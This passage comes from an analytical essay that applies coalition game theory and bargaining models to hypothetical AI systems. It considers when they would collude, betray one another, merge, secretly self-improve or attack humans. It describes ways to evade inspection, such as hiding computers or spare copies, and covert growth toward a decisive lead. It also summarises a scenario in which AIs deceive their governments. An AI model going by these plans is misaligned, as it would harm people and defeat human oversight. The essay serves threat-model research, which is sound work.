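When the players agreed on a coalition and how to split the prize at the same time, the strong player paired with one weak player in 86% of winning coalitions if it had 7 votes and in 95% if it had 9. In other sessions, the players formed a coalition first and split the prize afterwards, and a split needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 7 of the 11 votes still needed its partner's consent, but one with 9 of 13 could dictate the split.

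| Strong player's votes | Split agreed | Pacts of strong and one weak | Weak partner's average share in such a pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | With the coalition | 86% | 0.34 |
| 9 | With the coalition | 95% | 0.32 |
| 7 | Afterwards | 89% | 0.49 |
| 9 | Afterwards | 37% | 0.26 |

A weak player could expect a third of the prize by allying with the other two weak players. Joining the 7-vote player was much better, and almost everyone did it. Joining the 9-vote player was worse, and the three weak players formed about half of the winning coalitions themselves. The two extra votes hurt the strong player because they made it a risky partner without letting it win alone. Its average share was 32% when the players divided the prize afterwards, half of what it got when they agreed on the split in advance.

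### Coalitions that turn on their own members

In that experiment, a weak partner could at worst leave with nothing. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a harsher setting, in which the winners of one round can eliminate the losers and then turn on one another.

Each agent has a fixed amount of power. A randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition, and the agents vote on it. If those in favour hold more than half of the current group's power, the coalition eliminates everyone outside it. The survivors then play the same game among themselves until they stop eliminating one another and divide a prize. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tests a version in which the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power, so each agent wants to share it with as little other power as possible. The model assumes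 that every agent foresees all the later rounds.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no winning group of its own members would gain by turning on the rest. Such coalitions can be found by starting with the smallest. A single agent is self-enforcing because it has nobody to turn on. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members have exactly equal power. Otherwise, the stronger has more than half of the pair's power and will eliminate the weaker. When three agents have different amounts of power, two of them may be able to eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker agent therefore refuses to take part, and the group of three survives unless one member has more than half of the group's power.

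Now take four agents with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and call each one by its power. They have 22 in total, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. Agent 10 can't win alone. These are all the coalitions that can:

| Winning coalition | Power | What happens next | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Nothing | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | Agent 10 eliminates its partner | 10 |
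| 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | Agent 10 eliminates both partners | 10 |
| All four | 22 | Agents 3, 4 and 5 eliminate Agent 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |

The group of 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing because no member has more than half of the group's 12 units of power. Agents 4 and 5 could together eliminate Agent 3, but Agent 4 would then face Agent 5 alone and lose, so it would refuse. Agent 3 would refuse to help either of the others for the same reason. Each agent is safe because the weaker partner in any plot needs the intended victim as protection from the stronger one.

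Agents 3, 4 and 5 have a strong reason to remove Agent 10. If all four stayed, the three would get 14%, 18% and 23% of the prize. Without Agent 10, they would get 25%, 33% and 42%.

Agent 10 can anticipate this and will look for an ally. It might promise Agent 5 nine tenths of the prize for joining it. But once they had eliminated Agents 3 and 4, Agent 10 would have twice Agent 5's power and could take everything, so Agent 5 can't rely on the promise. Agents 3 and 4 would turn down such an offer for the same reason, and so would any two of the three together. If Agent 10 could first raise its power above 12, it would need no allies, which gives it a reason to improve itself.

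In this example, the model's prediction matches Riker's, since agents 3, 4 and 5 have the least combined power of any winning coalition. The predictions differ in the case that Jandoc and Juarez studied, where three agents have powers of 20, 35 and 45. Agents 20 and 35 form the winning coalition with the least power, but Agent 35 could then exclude Agent 20, so Agent 20 should refuse. The weaker member of any pair faces the same risk, so the model predicts that all three will stay together.

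That protection depends on the number of agents. The four systems that share the data centres might have powers of 9, 10, 11 and 12. Any three of them can beat the fourth and form a self-enforcing group, so all four can't stay together. Agents 9, 10 and 11 do best by eliminating Agent 12, because they have the least combined power of any three, which gives each of them a larger share of the prize. So a system that is slightly ahead may be in more danger than one that is slightly behind. More generally, if agents are nearly but not exactly equal, groups of three and seven are self-enforcing and groups of two, four, five and six aren't. Seven is self-enforcing because any smaller majority would have four to six members and would later break up.

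### Changing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the losers being permanently eliminated. Suppose Agent 3 joins Agent 10 and they take the prize, but Agents 4 and 5 survive with their power intact. Agent 10 can't then safely betray Agent 3, because the other three would have a combined power of 12 against its 10. This makes a pact with the strongest agent much less dangerous. But the surviving losers can also reopen the bargaining, which returns the agents to a game with an empty core, where no deal is stable.

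Partial losses fall in between. Agents 4 and 5 could protect Agent 3 after the first conflict only if they had kept more than seven ninths of their power. An AI system that lost its computers would lose much of its value as a protector, so the model's harsh assumption is more realistic for AI systems than for parties in a parliament, which keep their seats in opposition.

Uncertainty about power makes the attack on Agent 10 a gamble. If Agents 3, 4 and 5 would lose everything by failing, and could instead share the prize peacefully with Agent 10, they should attack only if their chance of winning is above 12/22, or about 55%. An agent may also have as much reason to check its allies' strength as its enemy's. If Agent 5 secretly had a power of 8, the three would still beat Agent 10, but Agent 5 would then outmatch the other two, 8 to 7.

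If agents can make binding promises, the strongest agent goes from being left out to being the preferred partner. Agent 3 gets 25% of the prize in the coalition against Agent 10, so Agent 10 could win it over by guaranteeing it 30%, and keep 70%. Agents 4 and 5 would otherwise get nothing, so they might offer to join Agent 10 for less. In sessions with the same structure, Ke and colleagues let players settle the split in advance. The strong player usually made a pact with one weak player, who got about a third, roughly what each weak player would have got if all three had joined together.

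Unenforced promises didn't have this effect. In further sessions, players could send messages about how they meant to divide the prize. The 9-vote players asked for 49% on average in their messages and then demanded 70% once the coalition had formed. More than half of those who named a split went back on it. The weak players weren't persuaded, and pacts with the strong player made up 35% of winning coalitions, about the same as without messages. How AI systems could make such promises binding is a separate problem.

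### When players can't work out the game

The models also assume that everyone reasons correctly many steps ahead and trusts the others to do the same. Jandoc and Juarez tested this with 132 students at the University of Hawaii, who played the game with powers of 20, 35 and 45. The model predicts that all three players will always stay together, but they did so in only about 30% of the earlier games and 40% of the later ones. In the first few games, a single player usually ended up with everything.

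Betrayal was profitable because some students made the mistake of accepting a pact when they were the weakest player. Nearly three quarters of the opening proposals by players with a power of 35 were for a pact with the weakest player, and about two in five of these passed. When they did, the stronger player went on to take the whole $5 prize 70% of the time. Proposing this pact earned $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three players stay together. Even a player who understood the game perfectly would therefore have proposed the pact, as long as enough weak players would accept it.

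Players improved with experience. The researchers classed 29% of them as short-sighted in the early games and 19% in the later ones. All three players stayed together in about 62% of groups when the prize for the last game was $50, compared with 40% when it was $5 or $20. There were too few sessions to be confident about that difference. AI agents that can reason further ahead than students might come closer to the prediction. But weak reasoners could do worse in a group with strong ones than in a group where nobody sees far ahead, because the strong reasoners would know whom to exploit.

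More complicated bargaining can also make people more equal. Agranov and colleagues had students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine divide a prize by majority vote in groups of three. Some games allowed one proposal and others up to three, and the students knew in advance who would make the next one. Theory predicts that the first proposer will take all or nearly all of the prize in every game, as Alice does. But on average they got less than three quarters of it even in the simplest games, and about half or less in the longest.

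| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits within the coalition, Caltech | 22% | 52% |
| Equal splits within the coalition, Irvine | 13% | 81% |

These figures count splits that are equal among the members of the winning coalition, which may have two or three members. In the three-round games, most of the equal splits at Caltech and about half of those at Irvine were between two players who left the third with nothing. So complexity made people much fairer to their partners, but they often still left the third player out.

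This was partly because proposers could no longer tell who was weak. At Irvine, nearly two thirds of the offers to a single partner in the two-round games went to the player who, according to theory, was stronger. These proposers seem to have looked at what each player would get if every proposal failed, but strength depended on who would propose next.

An equal split can also be the best offer for a selfish proposer who doesn't know what others will accept. Suppose the proposer thinks a partner's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of x then passes with probability x and leaves the proposer with 1 − x. If the proposer expects a payoff of d when the offer fails, its average payoff is x(1 − x) + (1 − x)d, which is highest when x = (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing from further bargaining should therefore offer the partner half, and one who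 expects 0.2 should offer 0.4, with nothing for the third player in either case.

Voters showed no sign of caring about fairness in the simplest games, but in the longest ones they were more likely to reject unequal proposals. This made the proposers' near-equal offers to weak partners close to the most profitable ones available. Even an agent that could solve the game exactly would have earned less from these voters by demanding the most it could get in theory.

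## What could hold a coalition of AI systems together?

Winning can remove a coalition's reason to exist. Two agents can ally to beat a third, but once they have, each would gain by taking the other's share. A few coalitions are self-enforcing because their members' strengths happen to balance. Others face the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

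The earlier table of ten units of computing power can also describe the situation after A and B have beaten C and agreed to keep five units each. Each still does better by seizing more, getting 8 units instead of 5 if the other keeps to the deal and 3 instead of 2 if the other breaks it. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, but so far these are mostly theorems and arguments about idealised agents.

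### Repeated dealings and reputation

People often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose A and B face the same choice every month, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has seized more than its share. An agent that keeps the deal gets 5 a month, while one that breaks it gets 8 once and 3 a month afterwards. If the chance of another month is always δ, keeping the deal is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total and breaking it is worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is 0.6 or more.

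This stops working if one betrayal could end the game. Suppose a seizure has a chance r of crippling the victim, so that the betrayer gets all ten units every month from then on. With δ at 0.9, betrayal is the better choice if r is above about 24%. More patience raises this threshold only slightly, because a patient agent also puts more value on getting all ten units in later months. However close δ gets to 1, the threshold never rises above two sevenths, or about 29%.

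A system may keep its agreements to protect its reputation with others. If the weather forecaster sees the drug designer cheat the theorem prover, it can refuse to deal with the drug designer later. This threat deters cheating only if onlookers notice the betrayal, recognise the culprit next time and still have enough power for their refusal to matter. Software that can copy itself may be able to avoid recognition by returning under another name. Reputation would also fail to deter the biggest betrayals, because they would leave onlookers with no power.

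If members can foresee the last round, cooperation suffers well before it arrives. If nobody will cooperate in the last round, nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So reputation is likely to hold a coalition together much better while the members still need each other than after they have won.

### Programs that read each other

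Unlike a person, a program might be able to show others the process that will decide whether it keeps a deal. In a program game, each player submits a program that will choose on its behalf, and each program receives the other's code as input. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, though the name "program equilibrium" comes from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

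For A and B, cooperating means keeping to the even split and defecting means seizing more. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 5. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 3. So they cooperate even though they play only once and nobody enforces the deal.

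CliqueBot is very fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch notes that it would defect against a copy of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (Filan, 2026) that people who write their programs independently would find it very hard to make them match. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

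A more robust program looks for a proof about what the other program will do. Oesterheld's simplest example searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against a copy of itself, both halves of the statement describe the same action, so the proof is trivial. The proof still works if the two programs' code differs only in spacing.

FairBot, a program analysed by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of P would show each FairBot that the other cooperates, so both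 would cooperate and P would be true. A proof system can establish this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

A defector can never exploit FairBot, as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and get 8 instead of 5. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

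| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Itself, written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch's 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to searches limited to proofs of a given length, and two FairBots still cooperate if both limits are high enough.

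The statement a program tries to prove also matters. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, which sounds friendlier than FairBot's rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same search limit, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects. The proof, which has been checked by computer, relies on a symmetry. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as bare labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot must be the one that defects, because no other program can exploit it.

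Two CupodBots with a large enough search limit defect against each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees that each can find a proof that the other will defect. Filan likens this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A developer who wanted to build a trusting system could easily choose the wrong design.

A program can also run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. In Oesterheld's solution, each program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and simulates the other the rest of the time. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 steps on average, always at a program that cooperates, and each program in the chain copies that choice. Such a program also cooperates with FairBot, so the two sides needn't use the same method.

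These programs make cooperation possible, but they don't ensure it or make it fair. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and so are some very lopsided deals. If A's program cooperates 60% of the time and B's cooperates every time, A gets 6.2 on average and B gets 3.8. B may still accept this if A's program would otherwise always defect and leave B with 3. The agents would therefore still have to bargain, and could disagree about what is fair.

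A rival may also reveal only part of its code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight programs that each receive a probability estimate of which program they face. Each program cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would choose to cooperate with. When the programs needed to be 80% confident, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. Removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough when they needed only 50% confidence, and full transparency was necessary when they needed certainty.

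The jump from 47% to 48% depends on an unproven assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, there is no single threshold, but full cooperation still appears when transparency is high. More transparency helps in both cases, at least among these eight simple programs.

Language models can already play such games because they can write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. An agent that expects others to read its code has a reason to write code that misleads them.

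### Checking what a rival is running

All of these results assume that each program can reason about the other, and that the code it sees is the code that runs. Neither would be easy to arrange between today's AI systems. They are neural networks, made up of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove much about what one will do. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs as a metaphor for agents with good beliefs about each other. Whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs is an open question.

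An online discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code*, addresses the second assumption. An agent can easily send a rival a file of code, but the rival has no obvious way to tell whether the agent is running it. The rival could attach instruments to the agent's processors, or check the agent's activity logs against the code and its visible behaviour. At best, this would show that the agent runs the code, but the agent could be running something else as well.

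One participant suggests using up the agent's spare capacity. If the agent has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program needs 60, the rival can demand answers to puzzles that take about 40 units to solve and are easy to check. Another participant replies that the agent might have a faster way to solve the puzzles. It might also have computers that the rival doesn't know about. Even an agent that passes a perfect inspection today could install different code tomorrow.

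This seems to me the most serious practical objection, because it gets worse as the stakes rise.

 The more an agent could win by betraying its partners, the more it can afford to spend on a convincing fake.

### Cooperation through similar reasoning

Agents might not need to inspect each other if they know that they think alike. If A and B are copies of one system and face the same choice, they will probably choose the same way, so A can treat its own choice as evidence of B's. If A cooperates, B has probably cooperated too and each gets 5, whereas if A defects, B has probably defected and each gets 3.

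The argument is older than the work on programs. Barasz and colleagues quote a version by J. V. Howard, who compared the players to two good students who must get the same answer when given the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" and thought it could extend to anyone who knew the others were similarly capable.

The players don't have to be identical. If A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability p, A expects 5p + 2(1 − p) from cooperating and 3p + 8(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is above 0.75. Their goals can also differ, as long as they reason about the choice in the same way.

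Critics object that A's cooperation would be evidence that B will cooperate too, but wouldn't cause B to. A gets more by defecting whatever B does. Decision theorists still disagree about this, even for exact copies. Barasz and colleagues call Hofstadter's broader claim controversial, "to say the least".

Similarity is also hard to judge. Oesterheld points out that people rarely face a nearly identical opponent, whereas two copies of a language model can easily end up in the same game. There is much less theory about opponents that are similar but not identical. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the philosophical literature discusses opponents other than exact copies only informally. That paper studies players who cooperate with opponents that are similar enough to themselves.

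Agents that reason by the same methods can still start from different assumptions, as the Center on Long-Term Risk argued about bargaining. They may also be in different positions. After a victory, a member with 60% of the coalition's power faces a different choice from one with 40%, so neither can simply infer the other's decision from its own. Some writers on AI expect the problem to shrink as systems improve, because good reasoners should converge on the same methods, but these differences could remain. Similar reasoning is most promising as a basis for cooperation among copies of one system, which are also the agents least likely to have incompatible goals.

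### Merging

Agents that merged would not have to trust each other indefinitely. They would build one successor that serves a compromise between their goals, and hand their resources to it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice between trading and merging to the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each other's secrets. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have to manage people whose interests differ from the owners'.

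Dai thought that AI systems could merge without taking on this last burden, because the new system would pursue the agreed goal as its own. Each AI would need to check only once, during construction, that the successor had that goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

In the simplest version, the successor maximises w·U1 + (1 − w)·U2, where U1 and U2 are the utility functions of the original agents, A and B, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Bargaining strength could determine w. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and the agents agree that A's goal should get 70% of the computing power. If A's share is x, A's utility is √x and B's is √(1 − x). The successor then divides the computing power so that x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))². For x to be 0.7, w has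 to be about 0.60. If the agents set w to 0.7 instead, A's goal would get about 84% of the computing power.

The formula can leave one agent's goal with nothing if each extra unit is worth as much to the agents as the last. The successor then gives everything to A's goal if w is at all above 0.5, and everything to B's if it is at all below. The agents could fix this by drawing lots, or by slightly altering the utility functions so that each extra unit counts for less than the last. They must also agree on a scale for the utility functions, because multiplying U2 by ten would have the same effect as giving B a much larger weight.

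### When the parties have different beliefs

A fixed w is not the best deal if the agents disagree about the facts. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

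If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this because it amounts to a bet that each is confident of winning. A robot with a fixed w can't do as well for both, because it would halve the cake if w were between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise favour the same person whichever colour it saw.

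Critch's general result is that the machine must judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and must shift its priorities towards whichever party better predicts the machine's observations. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine then saw. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the robot sees red, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. A second observation that fitted her beliefs equally well would raise her weight to almost 99%.

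So a merger between equals could end with one party's goal getting almost no weight. Both would have agreed to this, since each expected to be the better predictor. But the loser would then wish it had never merged, and it might try to leave if it still had resources of its own.

The result applies only if the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she would want to learn from him before betting. Critch adds that a full theory would have to account for what each party could get without a deal, and for each party's incentive to exaggerate how much that is.

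### Could the merger itself fail?

Dai's proposal assumes that each system has a utility function it can hand over, but a neural network has no such function written down where a person or another system could read it. One reply is that the agents would only need to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those evaluations. But those parts may not be separate from the rest of the network. An agent that had to describe its own goals could also overstate how much it cares about the disputed issue.

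Each agent has one chance to cheat when they build the successor. If A can hide a preference for its own goal in the design, A gets everything once B has handed over its resources. In the discussion of source code, a sceptic argues that trusting the successor is the original trust problem in another form. Others reply that the agents could build it in a neutral place where both can watch every step. This would help, because each could check it before giving anything up, but they would have to understand what they were checking. If they can't read each other's networks, they may not be able to read a new one either.

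The agents could limit the risk of the handover by transferring their resources in turns. If each gives up a hundredth of its resources at a time, an agent that stops early gains only about that much. This doesn't protect against an agent that hid some of its computers, or a spare copy of itself, before the transfer began.

If merging did work, it would change which coalitions can last. An agent with a power of 3 could safely join one with a power of 10, because a single merged agent would replace them both and neither could turn on the other. Both would benefit, but everyone else would have reason for alarm, since outsiders would have no internal rivalries to exploit.

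*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals that their makers didn't intend. They persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, supposedly to keep the peace and serve humanity, but the successor actually carries out a bargain between the two AIs to divide resources according to their existing power. Both sides monitor the factories that make its chips, which run only the successor. The story shows what a merger might look like, but it isn't evidence that one would work, because it assumes that the two AIs can verify the design.

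### Does cooperation get harder with more systems?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that several highly capable AI systems would not inevitably act as one, contrary to a common assumption. He thinks secret cooperation is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold. It becomes fragile when there are many systems with different histories and goals, they can exchange little information, and a single defector could ruin the plan.

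If each system independently has a 95% chance of sticking to a plan that needs all of them, the plan survives 81% of the time with four systems, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. But if any eleven of the twenty were enough to win, the plan would almost never fail for lack of members. The systems' choices may also not be independent, especially if they share training methods or reason alike.

The usual reply to Drexler is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, however people had arranged them. Like Drexler's claim, this is only an argument, and it leaves out the difficulties of verification and bargaining. But Drexler claims only that people could arrange some groups of systems so that cooperation fails. That leaves open what systems would do if they could choose their own partners and talk as much as they liked. The four systems that share the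 data centres are few and have good reason to talk, and their different goals give them something to trade.

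## When would a system improve itself instead of sharing power?

An agent can get more of what it wants by trading with partners or by improving itself. The drug designer could accept a quarter of the region's computing power now, or it could avoid any lasting deal, work on improving itself, and come back once it had a decisive lead.

The comparison is like the earlier one between sharing and fighting, except that q is now the agent's chance of reaching a decisive lead before anyone stops it. Faster improvement and secrecy raise that chance. Growth by its rivals lowers it, because the agent must then improve more to gain that lead. How bad failure would be for the agent matters in the same way as before.

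An agent may also need things that only its allies have. In the earlier example of joint production, agent A had eight units of computing but only two of energy. If self-improvement uses equal amounts of both, A would leave three quarters of its computing idle unless it traded with B or C. An agent that improves by building a successor also runs the risk that the successor has different goals.

### A race against a coalition

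The example of four agents with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 can show how these factors combine. Acemoglu and colleagues' model keeps everyone's power fixed, so the growth described below is an addition to it.

Suppose the three weaker agents have a combined power of 12. If the strongest agent has less than 12, the other three will eliminate it. If it has exactly 12, neither side has more than half of the total power, and nobody will risk an alliance with the strongest, so all four survive and it gets half of the prize. If it has more than 12, it needs no allies and takes everything. The strongest agent therefore gains nothing by growing from 10 to 11, but gains the whole prize by growing from 11.9 to 12.1.

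Suppose the strongest agent starts with a power of 10 and raises it by 10% a month. If the others' power stays at 12, the agent passes them in month two, with 12.1. If their power grows by 5% a month, it passes them in month four, with 14.64 against 14.59. Suppose also that each month the others have a 10% chance of discovering what the agent is doing, and will eliminate it if they do.

Whether the agent should try to grow alone depends on what it would get otherwise. In the original model, the others will eliminate it unless it outgrows them, so any chance of doing so is worth taking. But suppose a binding agreement offers it a share equal to its part of the total power, 10/22 or about 45%. An agent with linear utility should then try only if its chance of success is above 45%, and one with square-root utility only if it is above 67%.

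| Rivals' monthly growth | Month in which it passes them | Chance of getting there undiscovered | Linear agent | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 81% | Grows alone | Grows alone |
| 5% | 4 | 66% | Grows alone | Shares |
| 8% | 10 | 35% | Shares | Shares |
| 9% | 20 | 12% | Shares | Shares |
| 10% or more | Never | None | Shares | Shares |

The rivals' growth rate matters most when it is close to the agent's own. Raising it from 8% to 9% doubles the time the agent needs. If pooling their improvements let the three weaker agents grow a little faster, it might protect them better than closer surveillance would. The table ignores the months the agent spends without a share. Those months would make an impatient agent more willing to take the deal.

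### Why rivals might strike first

The three weaker agents can make the same calculation. If they know the strongest will pass them in month two, they have to act before then or not at all. A promise from the strongest to keep sharing wouldn't reassure them, because of the commitment problem described earlier. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war in this way.

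Suppose A is growing and B is not. They have ten units of resources to divide, one of which arrives now and nine later. A fight destroys a fifth of whatever is still to come, and the winner takes the rest. B has a 60% chance of winning a fight today, but only a 10% chance after A has grown.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 units, and A expects 3.2. Both would prefer a deal that gave each five. But once A has grown, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.48 of the nine later units by fighting, so it will never leave B more than 2.52. A would be willing to compensate B now, but it has only one unit to give. B can therefore count on at most 3.52 units from peace, and it attacks because it expects 4.8 from fighting.

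A smaller shift wouldn't cause a war. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could get up to 6.4 units from peace. In Powell's general result, war is certain when the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is worth more than what the two sides would save by not fighting. For parties that care about the future almost as much as the present, this condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If d is 0.2, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If d is 0.05, just over 5 points is enough. If d is 0.5, no shift is large enough.

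The same mechanism explains why a first-strike advantage is so dangerous. Suppose two equally strong agents each have a 0.65 chance of winning if they strike first and a 0.35 chance if they wait to be attacked. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, striking first is worth 0.52 of the original prize to either agent, and no split gives both that much. An agent that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power toward the rival.

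Powell also describes a war that can start without any shift in power, because keeping the peace takes too many resources. If two equally strong sides each had to use 15% of the total every month to guard against the other, peace would leave each with 35%. A fight that destroyed a fifth of the total would leave each with 40% on average, and the winner could stop guarding against the other side.

Shifts in power large enough to cause a war may be rare. Powell acknowledges in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the condition for war "seems to require a very large shift" and so may look doubtful in practice. A declining party can often respond by putting more of its resources into arms. AI agents that saw a rival growing could likewise put more of their computing power into improving themselves, which might keep the shift from becoming large enough to fight over.

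### When growth is secret

Rivals can respond that way only if they see the growth. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on military build-ups that rivals may not see. If rivals can see build-ups perfectly, there is no war, because no state would start a build-up large enough to matter when doing so would provoke an attack. If a build-up might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to try it, and its adversaries may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

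They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't building up. For example, suppose two equals, A and B, share a prize of 1, and B suspects that A is secretly approaching a decisive lead. If B waits, it keeps half of the prize if the suspicion is wrong and loses everything if it is right. If B attacks now, it expects 0.4, because a fight destroys a fifth of the prize and B can expect half of what remains. B should therefore attack if it thinks the suspicion is more than 20% likely to be right. At 25%, it attacks even though the suspicion is three times as likely to be wrong. If a fight destroyed only a tenth of the prize, B should attack at anything above 10%.

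This model is about states, but the problem could be worse among AI systems. Unlike a new data centre, which is hard to hide, a better training method might leave no visible trace, so rivals could have little more than suspicion to go on. The problem also gives an agent that wants to be left alone a reason to let others inspect it, if it can do so convincingly.

### Attacking before new rivals arrive

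Some writers on AI extend the argument to rivals that don't exist yet. Developers keep releasing new systems, and each may have slightly different goals from the last. An agent that waits therefore faces more competitors, even as it gets stronger.

In a simple version of this argument, an agent must first overpower the people who could stop it and then defeat every other AI system. If all the systems are equally likely to win the second struggle, the agent's chance of final victory is its chance of winning the first divided by the number of contenders. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance of winning the first struggle and there are two contenders, including itself. In one case below, that chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of contenders grows by half each year. In the other, the two growth rates are swapped.

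| Year of attack | Final victory if its strength grows faster | Final victory if the number of contenders grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.6% |

The fast improver waits until year four, when it would gain almost nothing by waiting longer, while the slow improver attacks at once, although it will almost certainly fail. So the systems most tempted to attack early would be the ones least able to win. They would have as much reason to attack each other as to attack people, because destroying a promising new rival is easier than fighting it later.

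The conclusion depends on the agents wanting nothing less than total victory. If the slow improver could secure 5% of the resources by agreement, it should prefer that to a 2.5% chance of everything, even if its utility is linear in resources. The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful, since an early system might use its head start to stop later ones from becoming contenders. The argument is most convincing for agents that can neither trust a deal nor keep up with newer systems.

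### Could one system pull ahead by itself?

Improving itself instead of sharing power makes sense for a system only if it can outpace everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether one system could do this. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It plans to keep its best tools to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to improve computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson thought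 this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools helped people work but didn't change their brains. An AI that redesigned itself would also improve its ability to redesign. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements, counting the first. If each leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing until something limits it.

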